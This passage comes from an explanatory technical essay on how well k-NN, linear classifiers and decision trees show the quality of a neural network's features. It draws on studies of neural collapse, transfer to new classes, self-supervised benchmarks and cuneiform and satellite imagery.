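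In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found unused information at this point in a network. Their prompts contained values assigned to names, then filler text, then a question about one of the values. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final-layer features, the same features its output head uses, identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. However, they trained the probe specifically on failed trials, so its rule might not work on trials the model got right.

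The head also doesn't use distances between examples, as k-NN does, or thresholds on single features, as a tree does. Evidence about what it uses has to come from its weights or from changing the features and observing the output, as Hada and colleagues did with their feature masks.

Another problem with using a decision tree as an explanation is that its rules may be simple but not understandable. A tree with nine splits is easy to follow, but a reader can't interpret a test such as "feature 217 is above 0.43" without knowing what feature 217 represents. Tredowicz and colleagues argue that an explanation needs recognisable parts as well as a simple rule for combining them.

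Their own components show how difficult the first requirement is. People have to name the components by looking at examples, and doing so can reveal unexpected evidence. In the two example images for the class "paddle", the components that count in favour of the class cover people's caps and the side of the boat, and no paddle is visible in either image. A tree fitted on unnamed features could depend on the same kind of evidence without its reader finding out.

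## What equal accuracy leaves open about the quality of the features

Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and k-NN on its features is exactly as accurate as the network. A researcher who then calls the features good could mean several things:

- New photographs of cats lie apart from new photographs of dogs.
- The features keep detail within each class, such as the breed of a dog.
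- The features are useful for new tasks, such as telling horses from cows.
- The features still separate cats from dogs in shifted data, such as drawings or photographs from a night camera.

Equal accuracy is direct evidence only about whether the features separate cats from dogs, because the test set measures nothing else. Features can separate the two classes perfectly and have none of the other qualities.

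### Features that contain only the network's answer

Hui and colleagues give an extreme example. Start with any trained classifier f that assigns each image to one of C classes, and build a new network whose penultimate-layer features are

h′(x) = e_f(x),

where e_c is a list of C numbers with a 1 in place c and 0 everywhere else. A few extra layers after f are enough to do this. With ten classes, every image that f labels "dog" gets the same ten numbers, whether it shows a poodle on a beach or a husky in snow.

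If f makes no training errors, every readout can then match it exactly, as with any fully collapsed features. These readouts also agree with f on every image, including those f gets wrong, so measuring agreement would not reveal the problem. Yet the features contain at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about an image. Nobody could recover the breed or the background from them, beyond what can be inferred from f's answer.

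Hui and colleagues also work out how much complete collapse would limit accuracy in a specific case. If a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups, animals and objects, and its features collapse fully on both training and new images, every image maps to one of two points. A classifier on the frozen features has to give all images at a point the same label, so it can use at most two of the ten original labels. If the ten classes are equally common, its accuracy on them is at most 20%. On the two-group task, k-NN, a tree with one split and the network's head could still all be perfect.

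Real networks do not reach this limit because their test features do not collapse fully. To test whether partial collapse is also harmful, Hui and colleagues ran two transfer experiments. On MNIST, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, using 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, they grouped eight of the classes into animals and objects and trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 images. They saved each network at several stages of training, then trained each saved version on other images to recognise the original ten digits or eight classes. Versions with more collapsed training features reached lower accuracy on the original classes.

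This is indirect evidence about frozen features, because the second round of training changed all the weights. Hui and colleagues mention that a linear classifier on the frozen features did much worse, but give no figures. The saved versions also differ in how long they had trained, so something other than collapse may have caused the decline. The MNIST result is especially uncertain because it is the best result from several learning rates, all tested on the same 100 images.

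### New classes

A more direct test is to freeze the features and try them on classes that were absent from training. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) took six image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on 15 classes of CIFAR-100, holding back five classes of flowers (sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses). They then fitted a linear classifier on 500 flower images and tested it on 360 others. They also measured the share of each flower image's nearest neighbours that showed the same kind of flower. Chance is about 20% on both measures.

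| Network | Accuracy on the 15 training classes | Linear classifier on the flowers | Neighbours of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97% | 90% | 36% |
| Swin | 95% | 67% | 24% |
| CvT | 95% | 80% | 31% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| PoolFormer | 93% | 83% | 33% |
| Pyramid ViT | 92% | 82% | 33% |

Swin, CvT and ConvNeXt V2 are equally accurate on their training classes, but Swin scores 13 points lower than the other two on the flowers. Pyramid ViT has the lowest accuracy on its training classes, yet it scores 15 points higher than Swin on the flowers.

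The five kinds of flower are probably harder to tell apart than the 15 training classes, so the features are not the only cause of the drop from one task to the other. The differences between networks are better evidence of feature quality, since all six were tested on the same flowers. These differences also depend on the data. When Dyballa and colleagues repeated the experiment on Chinese calligraphy, with the calligraphers as classes, the networks scored 98–99% on their training classes and a linear classifier scored 93–97% on the new ones.

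The flower scores appear to come from each network's best layer, which was often not the last. ViT's best layer was in the first third of the network. The penultimate-layer features could therefore be worse for new classes than the table suggests.

### Predicting poor transfer from the original classes

It would be useful to know that features will transfer badly before choosing a new task. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs in the penultimate-layer features of the original classes. They treat each class as a cloud of points and ask how many dimensions a linear classifier needs to separate the clouds. Project the clouds onto N random directions, and let N_crit be the smallest N for which they remain linearly separable at least half the time. Their theory gives

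N_crit = P · D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds and R their effective radius. Ψ, the utility, is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the network separates the clouds without wasteful compression. With two classes, D = 9, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is 10. If D falls to 4.5, N_crit falls to 5, so the original classes have become easier to separate.

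Chou and colleagues found that this kind of improvement tends to go with worse transfer. They trained five families of network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay and optimiser. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images, and their test accuracies were between 88% and 95%. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. Within each family, the correlation of effective dimension with accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.95 for CIFAR-100, and between 0.12 and 0.76 for CIFAR-10.

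Lower utility also predicted worse transfer, even though it makes the original classes harder to separate. So features can sometimes get better at new tasks without getting worse at the original one. Chou and colleagues suspect that the networks with low values have specialised too far, relying on a few features that happen to suit the original labels. The correlations fit this explanation but do not establish it.

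They then tried the measurements on 20 architectures from PyTorch, a software library that provides an older and a newer set of trained weights for each. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, but across nine other datasets they gave the better linear classifier in only 37.22% of comparisons. In RegNet_X_16GF, for example, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.06% to 82.72%, while accuracy at identifying types of aircraft fell from 41.77% to 28.01%. Choosing the weights by effective dimension and utility was right 73.02% of the time.

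The improvement from 37% to 73% overstates what the measurements add. Ties aside, always picking the older weights would have been right about 63% of the time. Choosing by effective dimension nearly always means choosing the older weights too, since they have the higher dimension in 14 of the 15 architectures that Chou and colleagues list individually. The two percentages also seem to come from different sets of comparisons, because 37.22% is 67 out of 180 but no whole number out of 180 gives 73.02%. WideResNet-50-2, the exception among the 15, is better evidence that the measurements help, because its newer weights have the higher dimension and did better on eight of the nine datasets.

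### Useful features with a poor k-NN score

A low k-NN score also doesn't mean that the features are poor. As in the example of the noisy cats and dogs, features that vary widely for unrelated reasons can outweigh the informative one in the distance calculation. The same happens if the informative feature has small values compared with the others.

The features can also contain information about the class in a form that none of these simple classifiers can use. Suppose a feature is a whole number between 0 and a million, and the class is whether that number is odd or even. The feature determines the class, but with 10,000 stored examples, the nearest one is typically about 50 away, so its label is correct only about half the time. A linear classifier or a tree with a few thousand splits would also perform near chance.

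k-NN gave a much lower score than other tests in *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation*, which compared a network trained on unlabelled cuneiform with one trained on everyday photographs:

| Test on 218 signs | Cuneiform network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN, k = 10 | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| Linear classifier | 43.7% | 25.2% |
| Further training of the whole network | 85.5% | 83.9% |

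The cuneiform network scored highest on all three tests, but its k-NN score alone badly understates how well a linear classifier can do with the same features. The 85.5% was measured after further training had changed the features, so it is not a score for frozen features. Some of the gap between k-NN and the linear classifier may be due to scale. The linear classifier received standardised features, whereas for k-NN the study only divided each vector by its length, which leaves features with large values as dominant as before.

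A poor readout can also hide differences between networks. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which statements in a logic puzzle were relevant to the answer. They used a language model's attention weights rather than penultimate-layer features, but the same problem applies to both. k-NN scored low, and on harder puzzles its scores barely differed between models with different training, while a linear classifier showed clear differences. Yao and colleagues attribute k-NN's poor results to its treating every attention weight as equally important.

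### k-NN as a test of self-supervised features

k-NN is nonetheless a standard test in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data, for example by giving similar features to two crops of the same photograph. Its developers want features for tasks that they cannot list in advance, and k-NN is a cheap way to compare many versions of a network.

A good k-NN score is also more informative for a self-supervised network than for one trained with labels, because training with labels itself pushes examples of a class together. If a self-supervised network places photographs of one bird species close together, this must come from the images and the training task. The features also cannot encode the network's own prediction of the species, because it has not learned to make one.

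The test still favours some features over others, because a single set of labels tests only one way of grouping the images. Developers decide what the network should ignore, for instance by training it to give a photograph and a recoloured copy similar features. k-NN might then be good at telling apples from bananas but bad at telling ripe bananas from green ones.

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, examined how well k-NN scores predict other results. They took 26 networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels and ranked them by k-NN, by a linear classifier and by fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further with labels. To compare rankings, they used Spearman's correlation,

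ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the difference between network i's two ranks. Identical rankings give ρ = 1.

On ImageNet, k-NN and the linear classifier ranked the 26 networks almost identically (ρ = 0.99). They could still disagree about which of two closely ranked networks is better. If one ranking swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, ρ would still be 0.991.

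The agreement depends on standardising the features, which greatly improved the scores of some networks, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, but made no difference to others, such as DINO. Networks that learn by filling in hidden patches benefited especially. The cuneiform network learns this way, so k-NN might have scored considerably higher on its features if the study had standardised them.

Marks and colleagues also tested the networks on eleven other datasets. On average, the ImageNet rankings from k-NN and the linear classifier correlated with the rankings on those datasets at 0.84 and 0.85, respectively. Fine-tuning was a less reliable guide. K-NN accuracy on datasets with new categories correlated at 0.96 with k-NN accuracy on ImageNet, but at only 0.62 with fine-tuned accuracy. Several networks with nearly the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet also had clearly different fine-tuned accuracy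 on three of the datasets. On bird species, the networks ranked in a similar order to ImageNet, but their accuracy could be far lower.

The study also weakens a popular argument for non-linear coding. Networks that learn by filling in missing parts of images often do poorly with a linear classifier but well after fine-tuning, and earlier researchers took this to mean that their features are rich but non-linear. Marks and colleagues found the same pattern in all the transformers, whatever their training task. DINO and MoCo-v3, the two methods available for both a ResNet and a transformer, showed the pattern only with the transformer. The gap may therefore have more to do with the architecture than the training task.

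### Features for an unknown task

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, examine which features suit k-NN when the task is unknown. They prove that, among feature distributions with the same total variance, an isotropic Gaussian gives k-NN the least bias. In this distribution, all features vary equally and independently, and each follows a bell curve.

Their version of k-NN averages the labels of all stored examples within a fixed radius r of the query. If the examples are denser on one side, the average leans towards that side. For a small radius, the squared bias over all queries is about

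r⁴τ²J/(p + 2)².

Here p is the number of features, τ measures how steeply the quantity to predict changes across feature space, and J measures how sharply the density of examples changes. For independent, normally distributed features with variances v₁, …, vₚ,

J = 1/v₁ + … + 1/vₚ.

Two features, each with a variance of 1, give J = 2. Variances of 1.9 and 0.1 have the same total but give J ≈ 10.5, so the squared bias is about five times as large. J also determines how much the weights of an ordinary linear regression vary from one training sample to another, so equal variances are best there too.

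This ideal, a round cloud of features, is a safer choice when the task is not known in advance. It is nearly the opposite of neural collapse, which produces tight clusters that are better when the task is to recognise the classes they represent.

The theorem does not guarantee good accuracy, though. It applies within a small radius of a query, and with hundreds of features, a feature bank of ordinary size has hardly any examples that close. In the first cats-and-dogs example, the 640 features had equal variance and formed an almost isotropic cloud. Only one of them was informative, and k-NN did little better than chance.

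The satellite study *Less Is More* trained the same type of transformer on the same images with two self-supervised methods, LeJEPA and DINOv2. LeJEPA pushes features towards a round cloud, while DINOv2 does not aim for one. Averaged over five tasks, k-NN scored 55.6 on the LeJEPA features and 57.3 on the DINOv2 features, and the linear classifier scored 63.3 and 63.8 respectively. LeJEPA's theoretical advantage did not lead to a better k-NN score here, but this does not contradict the theorem because the methods also differ in other ways.

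### When k-NN and linear classifiers disagree on the ranking

*Less Is More* mainly asks which satellite images are worth training on. With LeJEPA and DINOv2, k-NN and the linear classifier largely agree: every selection of 10% of the images beats the full archive on both. In another experiment, with a masked autoencoder and an archive of repeated images of the United States, they disagree. The scores are again averages over five tasks:

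| Training images | k-NN | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| Random 1% | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| Most built-up 1% | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| 1% without near-duplicates (SemDeDup) | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| 1% that is also varied within each image (GeoSelect) | 63.3 | 68.9 |

GeoSelect, the study's proposed method, ranks first under k-NN and fourth under the linear classifier. Across the five networks, the Spearman correlation between the k-NN and linear scores is 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the 26 networks of Marks and colleagues. But the linear scores span only 0.6 points, and the study had few independent runs, so chance alone could have changed their order. There is little reason to prefer any of the five networks based on the linear scores, and the k-NN ranking is a weak basis for choosing one.

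The same study also trained networks on radar images, using either the full archive or a 1% selection based on optical images of the same places. Using the selection lowered the k-NN score by 0.5 points but raised the linear score by 0.7, so the two scores disagree about whether the selection helps. In both experiments, k-NN used unstandardised features from masked autoencoders, the kind of network for which Marks and colleagues found that standardising matters most. Repeating k-NN with standardised features would show whether the disagreements are partly due to scale.

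### The same classes in shifted data

The data can also shift while the classes stay the same, for example from photographs to drawings. If the features of drawn cats land among those of photographed dogs, the head and k-NN can lose the same amount of accuracy. Equal accuracy on the original photographs does not indicate whether this will happen.

Marks and colleagues tested a change of style using ImageNet-D, which shows ImageNet categories in other styles. Rankings on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted rankings on these images less well than they predicted rankings on new categories. With fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.73 respectively. A network that does well on new classes therefore may not do well on familiar classes in a new style.

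Cuneiform provides a natural case, because scribes wrote the same signs differently over the centuries. The cuneiform study filled the feature bank with signs from one period and classified signs from another, keeping only signs that occur in both:

| Labelled signs → test signs | Most common sign | k-NN | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Babylonian → Middle Babylonian | 3.24% | 6.86% | 21.05% |
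| Middle Babylonian → Old Babylonian | 2.21% | 7.52% | 17.79% |
| Old Babylonian → Neo-Assyrian | 4.70% | 5.04% | 14.57% |
| Neo-Assyrian → Old Babylonian | 5.76% | 6.17% | 12.97% |

The first column gives the score for always guessing the most common sign in the labelled period. Between Old Babylonian and Neo-Assyrian, k-NN beats this guess by less than half a point. The network had trained on unlabelled signs from all three periods, so unfamiliar images don't explain the low score. Many Neo-Assyrian signs look very different from their Old Babylonian forms, and training a network to fill in hidden patches does little to give the two forms similar features. Some of the information still carries over, since the linear classifier scores two to three times as high as k-NN in every row.
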